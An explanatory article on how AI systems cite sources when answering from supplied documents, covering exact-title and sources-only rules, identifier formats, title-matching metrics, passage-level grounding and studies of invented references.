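# Citation faithfulness in AI answers written from several sources

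## What the two rules ask of a cited answer

Citation faithfulness is, roughly, the extent to which the documents cited in a language model's text support its statements. A language model is a program that produces text from patterns it learned in a very large body of writing. It can produce false statements as fluently as true ones, a fault that researchers call hallucination. To limit hallucination, the makers of chatbots, search engines and research tools often give the model documents along with the question and require an answer with references.

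A synthesised answer combines information from several documents. The model usually writes it under two rules: it must name each source exactly, and it must say nothing that the sources do not contain.

### From question to cited answer

The most common arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component picks out passages from a collection, and the software gives them to the model along with the question. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Cheng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as drawing on both the retrieved text and what it learned in training when it writes. Any given sentence in the answer may therefore come from either.

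Search can also happen at other times. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on text that comes with supporting evidence. Among the approaches that use outside documents, 58% retrieve them before the model writes, 18% retrieve them afterwards to find support for a finished answer, and 4% retrieve them during writing. In the remaining 20%, the user supplies the documents. According to the survey, plain RAG produces no citations, so developers have to add them.

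Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, defined the task in the form that much later work follows. The system receives a question *q* and a collection of passages *D*. It returns statements *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, and for each statement *s*ᵢ it cites a list *C*ᵢ of passages from *D*. They treated each sentence as one statement and allowed at most three citations for it. They also cut the collection into 100-word passages, partly because a person can check a short passage more easily than a whole web page. Sentences are convenient but coarse units, since one sentence may contain several claims (the smallest statements that someone can check on their own).

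Commercial systems do the same thing with more elaborate software. In Anthropic's *Citations* feature, a developer supplies documents, and the software splits them into sentences and returns the answer in blocks of text, each of which may include a list of the passages that support it. Anthropic warns that when developers use the feature to extract data, it does not guarantee a citation for every value. OpenAI's *citation formatting* guide adds a last step, in which a program should extract and validate the model's citations before the reader sees the answer.

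### What each rule requires

The exact-title rule requires a citation to copy the source's title or another fixed identifier exactly. An identifier is any string that points to the source, such as a title, a number, a web address, or a code issued by the system. OpenAI tells developers that the marker in the answer must exactly match the identifier of the supplied text, and its sample instructions tell the model not to invent identifiers.

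The sources-only rule requires an answer to contain only information from the supplied sources. A claim that the sources support is grounded. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* guide recommends explicitly telling the model to use the provided documents and not its general knowledge. The guide also describes having the model check its draft by looking for a direct quotation to support each claim and removing any claim without one.

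A single prompt often includes both rules. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, told their models to answer only from five numbered passages, end every sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" when the passages were insufficient. The sources-only rule is hardly workable without permission to abstain, because a model that must answer from inadequate documents has to get the missing part from outside them. The four models' abstention rates ranged from 15% to 52%, even though they received the same prompt and passages.

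Gao and colleagues name two ways the rules might prevent unsupported claims. A model that has to cite passages may follow them more closely and make up less, and a reader can check a claim against the cited passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) emphasizes the second, because citations make claims easier to verify but do not necessarily prevent hallucination.

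Their caution about the sources-only rule seems right, because the rule is normally just a sentence in the prompt, and nothing in the software stops the model from using its memory. The exact-title rule is easier to enforce, because a program can compare every identifier in the answer with the list of documents supplied. But checking by readers is limited, because people who use AI search rely on the citations as evidence and rarely open the pages, as Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note in *Verified Misguidance*.

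### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

A reader who does open the page can see whether it backs the claim. Whether the model used the page in writing the claim is invisible from there, and researchers apply the word "faithfulness" to both questions. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) a faithfulness gap means that an answer's citations fail to support what it claims. Wallat and colleagues, Khan and Bhuyan and *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) all reserve the word for cases where the cited document also influenced the writing. Two separate terms avoid the confusion:

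- *Citation support*: the cited source backs the claim.
- *Causal faithfulness*: the cited source backs the claim and also influenced the model in making it.

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difference with the question of Germany's capital. A model answers "Berlin" and cites a document that contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced it from its training and then searched for a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalisation. The output and the support for the citation are the same in both cases. Some evaluations therefore score citation correctness and faithfulness separately. *ProvenAI* (2026), for example, compares the cited titles with the titles of the documents known to hold the evidence, and in a separate test removes each document to see whether the answer or its citations change.

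### An invented example: the harbour ferry

In this invented example, a user gives a model three documents and asks how the local ferry service is doing and what it plans to do.

- Document A, "Harbour Ferry Service: Annual Report 2025", gives 1.0 million passengers in 2024 and 1.2 million in 2025.
- Document B, "Harbour Ferry Service: Passenger Survey 2025", reports that 78% of respondents were satisfied and that late boats were the main complaint.
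- Document C, "Harbour Ferry Timetable Review 2026", recommends two more evening sailings and gives no cost.

The model writes five sentences. The letters stand for the full titles.

| | Sentence | Source cited | What the documents contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passenger numbers rose 20%. | A | A has the two totals but no percentage |
| 2 | 78% of those surveyed were satisfied. | A | The figure is in B |
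| 3 | The review recommends two more evening sailings. | C | C has this |
| 4 | They would cost £400,000 a year. | C | No document gives a cost |
| 5 | Late boats were the main complaint. | none | B has this |

Sentence 2 cites the annual report when it should cite B. The claim is grounded, since B contains it, but a reader who checks the report will not find the figure there and may well conclude that the model made it up.

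Changing the cited letter cannot fix sentence 4, because none of the three documents contains its content. The model has to delete the figure or write that the review gives no cost. To a casual reader, this is the most persuasive error in the answer, because the title is real, the subject is right, and the previous sentence, which has the same citation, is correct. *Citation Failure* (2025) distinguishes response failure, where the answer itself is invalid, from citation failure, where the answer is sound but the citations do not adequately support it. Sentence 4 is a response failure, and sentence 2 is a citation failure.

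Published error rates often combine the two kinds of error. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) classified 5,140 numbered legal citations from 15 models and found that 53.2% were correct, 45.2% named a real law that did not support the claim, and 1.6% named a law that does not exist. The share of correct citations ranged from 23.1% for Nemotron 49B to 90.3% for GPT-5.4. The 45.2% could include both true statements with the wrong law attached, like sentence 2, and statements that no law supports, like sentence 4. These errors need different remedies, but the figure does not separate them.

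Sentence 5 has no citation, yet it obeys the sources-only rule, and the rule about how to write titles doesn't apply because the sentence contains no title. Prompts therefore tend to add another requirement, such as Gao and colleagues' instruction to cite for any factual claim. Their scoring method counts a statement without a citation as unsupported even if a supplied passage would have backed it (the section on checking support gives the formulas). An answer can also have many citations but none for the information the person asked for. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, someone asks how long a character in a novel was in a coma. The answer has five citations, on the word "novel" and on the book's title, which was already in the question, but none on "three months".

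Changing one title is enough to create an invented source. Suppose sentence 3 cited "Harbour Ferry Evening Timetable Review 2026". The recommendation is still in document C, and a reader with all three documents would guess what the model meant, but a reader with only the answer would search for a report that does not exist. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) found the same pattern in references to research papers and named it title drift, where the generated title is close enough to a real one to seem familiar but too different to match any record. A program can catch this by comparing cited titles with the list of supplied documents. It would not flag sentences 2 and 4, because their titles are correct.

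Lawyers face the same two problems. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) divides citation failures into fabrication, where the cited authority does not exist, and misrepresentation, where it exists but does not support the proposition. The exact-title rule is aimed at fabrication. It helps only indirectly with misrepresentation, by taking readers to the right document, where they can check whether it supports the claim.

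The remaining sentence, sentence 1, depends on arithmetic. The figure "20%" does not appear in document A but follows from the two totals, since (1.2 − 1.0) ÷ 1.0 = 0.2. Whether this breaks the sources-only rule depends on what it means for a source to contain something. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test that has become standard. A statement *s* passes if an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the cited passages. The paper explicitly allows reasoning over the passages, including arithmetic. One of its examples adds the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, to get 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The paper lists this among the difficult cases because the listener must also know which films make up the trilogy and assume that all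 three times refer to the cinema versions.

Sentence 1 is grounded by that test, though a checker that required a quotation containing the figure itself would delete it. A smaller problem is that even a correct calculation can give a claim more precision than its source has. If the annual report rounds its totals to the nearest hundred thousand, the true rise could be anywhere from about 10% to about 32%, and "about 20%" would be the safer wording.

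### Errors that pass both rules

If the annual report contained a misprint and the ferry really carried 1.1 million people in 2025, sentence 1 would be false but would still satisfy both rules, because neither can correct an error in the source. Rashkin and colleagues state that their test does not judge whether a statement is true, and they leave the quality of the source to other measures.

A BBC journalist published a blog post full of invented facts, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon presented them as true, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026). In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended one study as the most directly relevant and described it as peer-reviewed, but didn't mention that the journal had retracted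 the paper in April 2017. If the text given to a model has no retraction notice, an answer that follows both rules will still repeat the findings.

Representing a source accurately and choosing a suitable one are fairly separate skills. Seo and colleagues scored 761,495 citations from ten AI search models and judged that 30.6% distorted the cited page, while 27.1% came from a type of source unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. The model they label claude-haiku had the lowest distortion rate, at 12.3%, but drew 30.1% of its citations from unsuitable sources. For gpt-5, 42.3% of citations distorted the page and 8.0% came from unsuitable sources. Checking only whether pages supported the claims would have put claude-haiku far ahead of gpt-5 and missed its heavier use of unsuitable sources.

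The rules also don't cover what an answer leaves out. Deleting sentence 5 from the ferry answer would fix the missing citation, but it would also remove the passengers' main complaint. Gao and colleagues tested an extreme case, a system that copied the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that result. Its citation scores were almost perfect, but its answers covered little of what people had asked.

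## Naming the source by title, number or system code

A reader of the ferry answer sees a title after each cited sentence, but the model may not have written that title. In many systems, the model writes a short code and software replaces it with the title. This prevents almost all misspelled titles, but it does little to stop the model from citing the wrong document.

### From the model's text to the reader's screen

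A citation usually gets to the reader in five steps:

1. Software divides the sources into pieces that the model may cite and gives each piece an identifier.
2. The model writes the answer and puts an identifier, inside a marker, after a claim.
3. A parser (a program that searches the answer for the marker's pattern) extracts the identifier and records its position.
4. Software looks up the identifier in the list of supplied pieces.
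5. If the lookup succeeds, the software removes the marker and shows a title, a link or the passage itself. If it fails, the developer's program has to drop the citation, warn the reader or ask the model again.

In the format OpenAI recommends, the marker opens and closes with characters that ordinary writing does not use, so a parser can find it easily. Between them are the word "cite" and an identifier such as turn0file1. Counting starts from zero, so turn0file1 is the second file that the model's first search returned. The first number goes up once per search, so turn0file1 and turn1file1 are different documents.

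OpenAI advises developers to have the model write only the identifier and let software work out and display the exact location, such as a range of lines, because mixing the two too early tends to cause formatting errors. It also recommends markers similar to those in its models' training data, because unfamiliar formats cause more mistakes, especially when the model has little room to reason or the task is hard. These recommendations are plausible, but OpenAI publishes no error rates for them, so a developer with an unusual format would have to test it.

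Some citations fail at parsing even though the model picked the right source. In its sample instructions, OpenAI forbids citation markers inside bold text, italics or code, where they will not display correctly. It also forbids identifiers outside a marker.

### Choosing an identifier

The four common kinds of identifier have different weaknesses.

| Identifier | Copying | Uniqueness | Use to a reader |
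|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Long, so the model may drop or change words | Two documents can share a title | Readable, and searchable anywhere |
| Index number | Very short | Unique only within one list | Needs the list beside it |
| Web address | Long, often with meaningless strings | One page may have several addresses, and its content may change | One click, if the link works |
| System code | Short, with a regular pattern | Unique within one session | None until software replaces it |

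Short identifiers are easy to copy, but mistakes in them are hard to notice. If the model writes 1 instead of 2, the number still matches a source, and the reader goes to the wrong report. A title with a mistake in it usually matches nothing on the list of sources, so the error is easier to notice.

Web addresses are probably the worst way to have a model name a source, since one wrong character can break the link and the rest of the address gives few clues for repairing it. In OpenAI's format, the model cites even web pages by a code such as turn0url1, and the address stays in the source's metadata.

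System codes depend on software to record correctly which source each code refers to. OpenAI recommends that a source keep the same identifier from one run to the next. Numbering codes by search doesn't ensure this, because the same file gets a different code if the searches run in a different order. Software therefore has to replace the codes before anyone saves or shares the answer.

### What software can guarantee

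According to Anthropic's documentation, a model using the Citations feature writes citations in a fixed internal format, and software converts each one into a location and copies out the text found there. The developer therefore never handles the raw citation. The location is a range of characters in a plain text file, a range of pages in a PDF, or a range of blocks if the developer has divided the document by hand. Because software copies the passage, the model cannot misquote it.

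The result also includes the title the developer entered for the document. A program that prints this title satisfies the exact-title rule if the developer entered the right title. Page ranges in the result exclude the end page, so a citation to page 5 alone comes back as "start 5, end 6". A program that prints this as "pages 5–6" sends the reader to a page the model did not cite.

In May 2026, Anthropic's documentation described the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The Anthropic cookbook, a set of worked examples for developers, also rules out citations to documents or locations that the developer did not supply. This is a strong guarantee against invented sources, but a pointer to any passage in a supplied document is valid, even if the passage does not support the claim. For the invented £400,000 in the ferry answer, the feature could cite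 the line in document C that recommends two more sailings without breaking the guarantee.

Anthropic also warns that a prompt asking only for JSON, a format for structured data, may produce few or no citations. The model cannot cite images, or scanned PDFs without extractable text. It receives each document's title but cannot cite it. If the year 2026 appears only in the title of document C, the model has no passage to cite for the date of the timetable review.

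Anthropic reported in the May documentation that the feature was significantly more likely than prompting alone to cite the most relevant quotations, but gave no figures.

Developers can build a similar check. The research assistant in *AquiLLM* (2026) accepts only citations to passages that its search tools returned, and clicking a citation opens the document with the passage highlighted. If the model does not comply, a fallback produces a cited response anyway. Readers therefore always have a citation to check, but its presence does not show that the model followed its instructions.

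### Exact and loose title matching

When a model writes titles itself, or when researchers compare its citations with a list of correct ones, a program needs a rule for deciding whether two titles match. *ProvenAI* uses Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words that two titles share by the number of different words in the two together. For a cited title *t* and a correct title *g*:

sim(*t*, *g*) = |words in both *t* and *g*| ÷ |words in either *t* or *g*|

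A cited title counts as a match if its similarity to the nearest correct title is at least a threshold τ. The threshold is 1 in the exact test and 0.34 in the loose test, so titles pass the loose test if they share a little over a third of their words. Precision *P* is the share of cited titles that match a correct one, and recall *R* is the share of correct titles that a cited one matches. The final score, F1, is their harmonic mean, 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*), which is low if either is low.

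Applied to the ferry documents, the formula gives these results:

| Title in the answer | Title it should be | Similarity | Exact test | Loose test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour Ferry Service: Annual Report 2025 | Harbour Ferry Service: Passenger Survey 2025 | 4 ÷ 8 = 0.50 | Rejects | Accepts |
| Ferry Annual Report 2025 | Harbour Ferry Service: Annual Report 2025 | 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 | Rejects | Accepts |
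| Harbour Ferry Service: Annual Report 2024 | Harbour Ferry Service: Annual Report 2025 | 5 ÷ 7 = 0.71 | Rejects | Accepts |

The top row shows the mistake in sentence 2 of the ferry answer. The loose test accepts the wrong document because organisations tend to give their reports similar names. The exact test catches the error, but it also rejects "Ferry Annual Report 2025", which any reader would recognise.

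No threshold can accept the harmless abbreviation and reject the report for the wrong year, because the wrong report scores higher. Loose matching is useful for guessing which document a citation refers to, but a program should mark the result as a guess.

The exact test compares sets of words and ignores their order, so "Annual Report 2025: Harbour Ferry Service" would score 1 against document A, although a direct comparison of the two strings would reject it.

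*ProvenAI* ran both tests on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The exact and loose scores were both 71.55%. This fits a design in which the model writes tags such as R0 and R1 and software supplies the titles, so no title is abbreviated or misspelled. But the loose test should still accept a few wrong documents with similar titles, such as "Ed Wood" and "Ed Wood (film)", which have a similarity of 0.67. The identical scores are therefore slightly surprising, and they are not good evidence that loose matching is harmless elsewhere.

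An exact match proves only that the identifier in the answer belongs to a supplied document, as long as no two documents share that identifier. If software filled in the title, the match doesn't even show that the model can copy a title. *ProvenAI* treats a title match as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful citation, because the match doesn't test whether the passage supports the claim. A title match may not be necessary either, because a document missing from the benchmark's list of correct sources may contain the same fact.

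### Titles cited from memory

Models can also name sources without any documents in the prompt, though they often invent the references (the next section gives the rates). Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried to train models to do this reliably. They continued training Qwen2.5 models on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents, and linked each document's title to its contents. They chose titles because the models had remembered them better than numbers in preliminary experiments. That result concerns memory and does not show that titles are easier to copy from a prompt.

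To make titles usable as identifiers, the researchers merged near-duplicate documents and used a language model to name web pages that had poor titles or none. When a trained model wrote a citation, their software allowed only words that continued a known title at each step. With the ferry documents, a model that had written "Harbour Ferry" could continue only with "Service" or "Timetable".

This restriction prevents the model from inventing a title. But when the model would have invented one, it now has to write a real title instead, and a program that could have caught the invented title can't detect that the real one is wrong.

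The results, in percent, show how much the type of source matters. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 three worked examples, did not train it further and placed no restriction on titles.

| | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1: answer score | 52.7 | 29.6 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4.1: citation precision | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B without the added documents: citation precision | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
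| Qwen2.5-7B with the full training: citation precision | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 |

Results on Wikipedia overstate how well models can name sources, because its titles are usually the names of people, places or things. A model that can identify the subject of a question can often name a real, relevant article just by writing the subject's name. The title of a scientific paper is much harder to guess, and GPT-4.1 got none right even though it answered those questions well. It also got no web page titles right, but that result is weaker evidence because a language model had made up some of the titles for the study, and GPT-4.1 could not have learned them.

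Huang and colleagues checked whether the model they trained was merely guessing titles. In a separate experiment on the fictional documents, they ranked 6,822 titles by how close each was in meaning to the question and answer. The correct title ranked 208th on average. Citation precision was 55.9% where the title was easiest to guess and 40.0% where it was hardest, so guessing helped but did not explain most of the performance.

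A model may also know a document's title without being able to cite it as a source. When the researchers simply repeated the documents more often in training, the model's accuracy at naming a document from its full text rose from 27.0% to 74.6%, but its accuracy at naming the source of its own answers fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. A high score on Wikipedia titles is therefore weak evidence that a model could cite company reports or research papers from memory.

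### How much text one citation should cover

An identifier can stand for a whole document, a paragraph or a single line. OpenAI recommends blocks, such as one paragraph of a contract, as the default for most systems. Blocks are usually easier for models to cite than lines, and citing a block is more useful to the reader than citing an entire handbook.

With Anthropic's feature, the model can join consecutive sentences into a longer citation. Anthropic explained at launch that developers who prefer larger units can supply their own.

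A sentence often depends on the sentences around it. Suppose the ferry survey reads, "We questioned weekday commuters. Of these, 78% were satisfied." A citation to the second sentence alone supports the percentage but does not show that the survey questioned weekday commuters.

In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University (2026) measured the effect of unit size. They tested four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 585 questions about long documents. The models always saw the complete document. Only the size of the numbered units changed, and they were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences long.

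Larger units naturally produce citations with more text, and the extra text could improve the scores on its own. Wang and colleagues therefore compared only statements whose citations covered similar amounts of text, where

cited volume = number of cited units × sentences per unit

A model judged each citation. Precision was the share of cited units with relevant information, and recall was 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support from the cited units together. Citation quality was worst with the smallest units, usually single sentences, and in 75% of cases it was best with units of four to eight sentences. For citations covering 8 to 15 sentences, Llama-70B's F1 rose from 0.372 with one-sentence units to 0.667 with eight-sentence units. The correctness of the answers changed little, by −2.3% to +4.4% across the four models.

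The best unit size also depended on the task. With 16 to 31 cited sentences, Llama-70B did best with 16-sentence units when summarising government reports and with four-sentence units when answering questions that combined facts from several documents.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring favours large units. Suppose only one of a paragraph's eight sentences is relevant. A model has a precision of 1 if it cites the paragraph as one unit, but 1/8 if it cites the eight sentences separately, although the reader gets identical text.

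They answer that a model with a precise grasp of the evidence would cite only the relevant sentence. This is only partly convincing, because such a citation would have a volume of 1 and be excluded from the comparison. In the 8-to-15 range, the one-sentence condition includes only statements for which the model cited at least eight separate sentences, while the eight-sentence condition includes only statements for which it cited exactly one block. These may well be different kinds of statement. The 95% confidence intervals for Llama-70B's two scores also overlap (0.176 to 0.547 and 0.466 to 0.881).

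Recall is better evidence because it does not penalise irrelevant sentences. In the largest model's citations of 16 to 31 sentences, recall was highest with eight-sentence units and fell with 16-sentence units, while precision kept rising. Paragraph-sized units probably do have an advantage, which agrees with OpenAI's advice, but the jump from 0.372 to 0.667 likely overstates it.

### Finding the document and finding the passage

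A model can name the right document but cite the wrong passage in it. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, scored models separately on choosing documents and choosing passages. Their system, FullCite, requires a document identifier and a word-for-word quotation after every claim. With instructions alone, Qwen3-8B scored 58.08 out of 100 for documents on biomedical questions but only 6.18 for passages. Gemma-3-12B had a much smaller gap, scoring 36.57 and 28.84.

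Some of the gap may come from the scoring, which compares the model's quotation with passages that annotators or another model selected. A different passage that supports the claim equally well would lose points. Both models are also small, so the figures are a poor guide to what the best systems can do.

Many of the quotations had only a few words changed. One version of FullCite therefore searches the named document for the passage most similar to the quotation and replaces the quotation with it if the Jaccard similarity is at least 0.7. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B's passage score was 61.87 with this version, compared with 12.80 with instructions alone.

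A stricter version lets the model write only words that continue a real passage. In both versions, the model gets up to three retries after a failure. If those also fail, it replies that it cannot answer from the documents. On the general-knowledge questions, about 40% of attempts ended this way, partly because some documents had no explicit statement to quote.

Long PDFs make the task harder, since the evidence may be in a table or a figure. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CiteVQA*, asked 20 models 1,897 questions about page images from 711 PDFs, which averaged 40.6 pages. For each answer, a model had to give the coordinates of a box around the supporting paragraph, table or figure. A box matched the correct one if their shared area was at least half of their combined area, which is the Jaccard formula applied to areas instead of words.

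Their main measure, Strict Attributed Accuracy, gives one point only if both conditions hold:

- the answer scores at least 4 out of 5
- the cited evidence scores at least 4 out of 5 for relevance, or the boxes match at least 60% of the essential evidence

Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview had the highest strict score, at 76.0. GPT-5.4 had a slightly higher answer score than Gemini, 87.1 against 86.1, but a strict score of only 59.0. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, had an answer score of 72.3 and a strict score of 22.5.

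The strict score is more lenient than its name suggests, because a judging model can accept a citation whose boxes miss the essential evidence. GPT-5.4's boxes matched only 31.0% of that evidence on average, too little to account for its strict score, so at least some of its points must have come from the relevance judgement. Citations to the wrong page or the wrong element accounted for about 35% to 52% of failures, while slightly misplaced boxes accounted for only 1% to 5%.

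Ma and colleagues concluded that the weaker models lack a basic ability to locate evidence. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) found in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* that the output format causes much of the failure. They tested six open models on 719 of the single-document questions and had them quote their evidence, which software then matched to a region of the page. The citations located at most 8.1% of the essential evidence when the models gave coordinates, and between 25.9% and 46.9% when they gave quotations. Answer quality hardly changed for five of the six models.

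When Liu and colleagues asked for coordinates, one model gave a readable box in only 33.1% of its responses. In many of the others it answered the question and then described the location in words, with a page number, section title or table name. The scoring program could not use those descriptions.

Part of the improvement comes from the search software. For three of the six models, searching with the question and the model's answer found more of the evidence than searching with the model's quotations. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the answers themselves contain information about where the evidence is. It also means that software can often find a supporting passage after the answer is written, whether or not the model relied on that passage.

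Their system has the same weakness as restricting a model to known titles. It returns a region for every quotation, so an invented one leads the reader to a plausible-looking part of the page without warning. Liu and colleagues found that the similarity scores are informative enough that software could withhold low-scoring matches.

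## Invented and altered references

When someone asks a model for references without supplying any documents, some of the entries usually match no publication.

### Why invented titles look real

A language model writes a few letters or a word at a time, choosing continuations that its training made likely. Unless it has a search tool, it doesn't look anything up. References are an easy pattern to continue because their parts come in a fixed order. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe models combining real researchers' names, plausible titles and prestigious venues into papers that nobody wrote.

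For a famous paper, the likeliest title is often the true one, because the model met it many times in training. For an obscure paper, the same process may give a title that merely could have existed. When Xu and colleagues repeated their prompts, models tended to return to the same real papers but kept changing the invented ones. They measured this as

stability = 1 − (number of different titles ÷ total number of citations)

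GPT-5 scored 0.51 for valid references and 0.04 for invalid ones, so it hardly ever invented the same title twice.

Agreement between models is useful evidence that a paper exists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited 69,557 citations from ten models and found that accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same citation. Filtering citations this way probably favours famous papers and discards many real but obscure ones.

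According to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), training on human ratings may also penalise "I don't know" and reward confident, well-formed answers.

A model may predict a reference even when the user supplies enough information to look it up. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that the journal PNAS retracted a commentary in July 2026 after its authors used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed IDs into formatted references. Most of the commentary's dozen or more references matched nothing in public databases. Each PubMed ID leads to one record in a biomedical database, so a lookup would have returned the correct title.

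When the model copies titles from a supplied list, software can reject any invented title. The main remaining errors are then citing the wrong document and citing the right document for a claim it doesn't support.

### Exact, altered and non-existent references

Calling a reference "fabricated" when it only has a wrong year is imprecise. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) sorts references into three classes. The examples come from its test material.

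| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | A real paper with correct details | Ribeiro, 2019, "Observational Constraints on the Dark Energy Equation of State" |
| Minor | A recognisable real paper with errors in its details | The same title, dated 2020 and with one digit of its identifier changed |
| Major | A different paper, or one that does not exist | Farnsworth and Qanzar, 2016, "Temporal Dynamics of Quantum Gravitational Waves Using the HelioTrace Method" |

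The major class also covers a reference with an invented title and a working link to some other paper. A program that tested only the link would accept the reference.

To build the test, Khajavi and colleagues collected 982 real physics references and had GPT-4o-mini corrupt about two thirds of them. Their checking system searches scholarly databases, and the web if necessary, for the closest real publication. A language model then compares the reference with that publication and scores the match from 0 to 10. Scores of 7.25 or more count as exact and scores below 1.25 as major.

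The system classified 88.9% of 792 test references correctly. Its F1 score was 98.3 for major errors but 81.7 for minor ones, where a checker has to tell an acceptable abbreviation from a real mistake.

The original references may not all be correct, though. One dates a paper by Bean and Melchiorri to 2009, but the paper's identifier shows that it went online in October 2001. If other references labelled exact contain similar mistakes, a checker that notices them will lose points. The corruptions are also artificial, and models' own mistakes may be harder to sort.

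### How often models invent references

According to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Walters and Wilder (2023) reported that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. *This Reference Does Not Exist* (Byun, Vasicek and Seppi, 2024) also found GPT-4 much better than earlier models at getting titles and authors right, though its suggestions may have been no more relevant.

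In a much larger test, Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science and checked the titles of 331,809 citations against databases and the web. About half had no adequate match.

| Share of invalid references | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| By model | DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1: 14.23% | Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct: 94.93% |
| By field, averaged across models | Computation and language: 28.80% | Digital libraries: 80.19% |
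| By publication year given | 2000: 27.61% | 2025: 98.75% |

A model's average is a poor guide to its reliability in a particular field. DeepSeek's rate was 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in the category "other computer science".

The rise by year probably reflects what was in the models' training data. All 13 models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so most papers from 2025 appeared too late to be included. Older papers have also had more time to be mentioned in other texts.

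These rates come from unusually demanding conditions. The prompt required an exact number of references and forbade an empty list, so a model that could name only six suitable real papers had to invent the other four or break the instructions. The check covered only titles, so a badly garbled title counted as an invention and a real title with the wrong authors passed. Xu and colleagues call the rates a controlled baseline, not an estimate for ordinary use.

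Newer models still invent references when they can't search. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4%. Only two of the 26 models ever declined to give a reference. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate across all responses, but it gave a reference only about half the time, so its rate among the references it gave was roughly double that.

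The studies behind GPT-4's 18% in 2023 and GPT-5's 50.9% in *GHOSTCITE* used different subjects, prompts and definitions, so the figures don't show that models have become worse. The clearer changes are that a few models now decline some requests and many assistants can search before they answer. Assistants that search can still give broken or invented links, which a later section covers.

### Judging a reference and looking it up

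One possible safeguard is to ask a second model whether a reference is real. Xu and colleagues tested this with 100 references from their study of published papers, 50 valid and 50 invalid. Each of the 13 models saw one reference at a time and had to decide whether its title, authors, year and venue together described a real publication.

Average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Only ERNIE exceeded 50%, with 56%. It correctly rejected all 50 invalid references but also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones.

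The researchers had switched on web search and step-by-step reasoning, but through a third-party interface that, as they acknowledge, may not activate a company's own search tools. Search may have done little. When the same models generated references, those settings slightly raised the average rate of invented references, from 52.7% to 54.8%, whereas a working search tool should have lowered it. The checking test may therefore have mostly measured the models' judgement from memory.

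The invalid references were also hard cases, since authors and reviewers had failed to catch them before publication. Even so, 38% is oddly low, because random guessing should get about half right. I would not read it as a general estimate of how well models check references.

Looking up a reference either finds a record or doesn't, whereas judging it from memory depends on whether it seems familiar or plausible. Invented references seem plausible because models build them from likely parts.

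In Khajavi and colleagues' three-class test, web search raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 70.1% to 81.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 55.6% to 78.7%, without any worked examples. Their full system, which first finds a candidate and then asks the model only to compare the details, did better still.

### Invented references in published research

Automated lookups also flag valid references by mistake. Xu and colleagues ran an automated check on 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight leading AI and security conferences. It flagged 2,530 citations, which 16 research assistants spent about a month reviewing. More than half were valid, 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. Rejecting papers on the automated result alone would have punished many innocent authors.

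The invalid citations appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07%. The share rose to 1.61% in 2025, from an average of 0.89% in the previous five years. One NeurIPS 2025 paper cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by "Alex Brown and James Wilson". The researchers could not find this reference, and it looks very much like a model's invention.

Other cases had ordinary causes. Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for a real paper, AugMix, probably because a website's "cite" button supplied it. Months before ChatGPT's release, a 2022 security paper cited a conference article that did not exist. The lack of any record of a cited work is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a language model wrote the reference.

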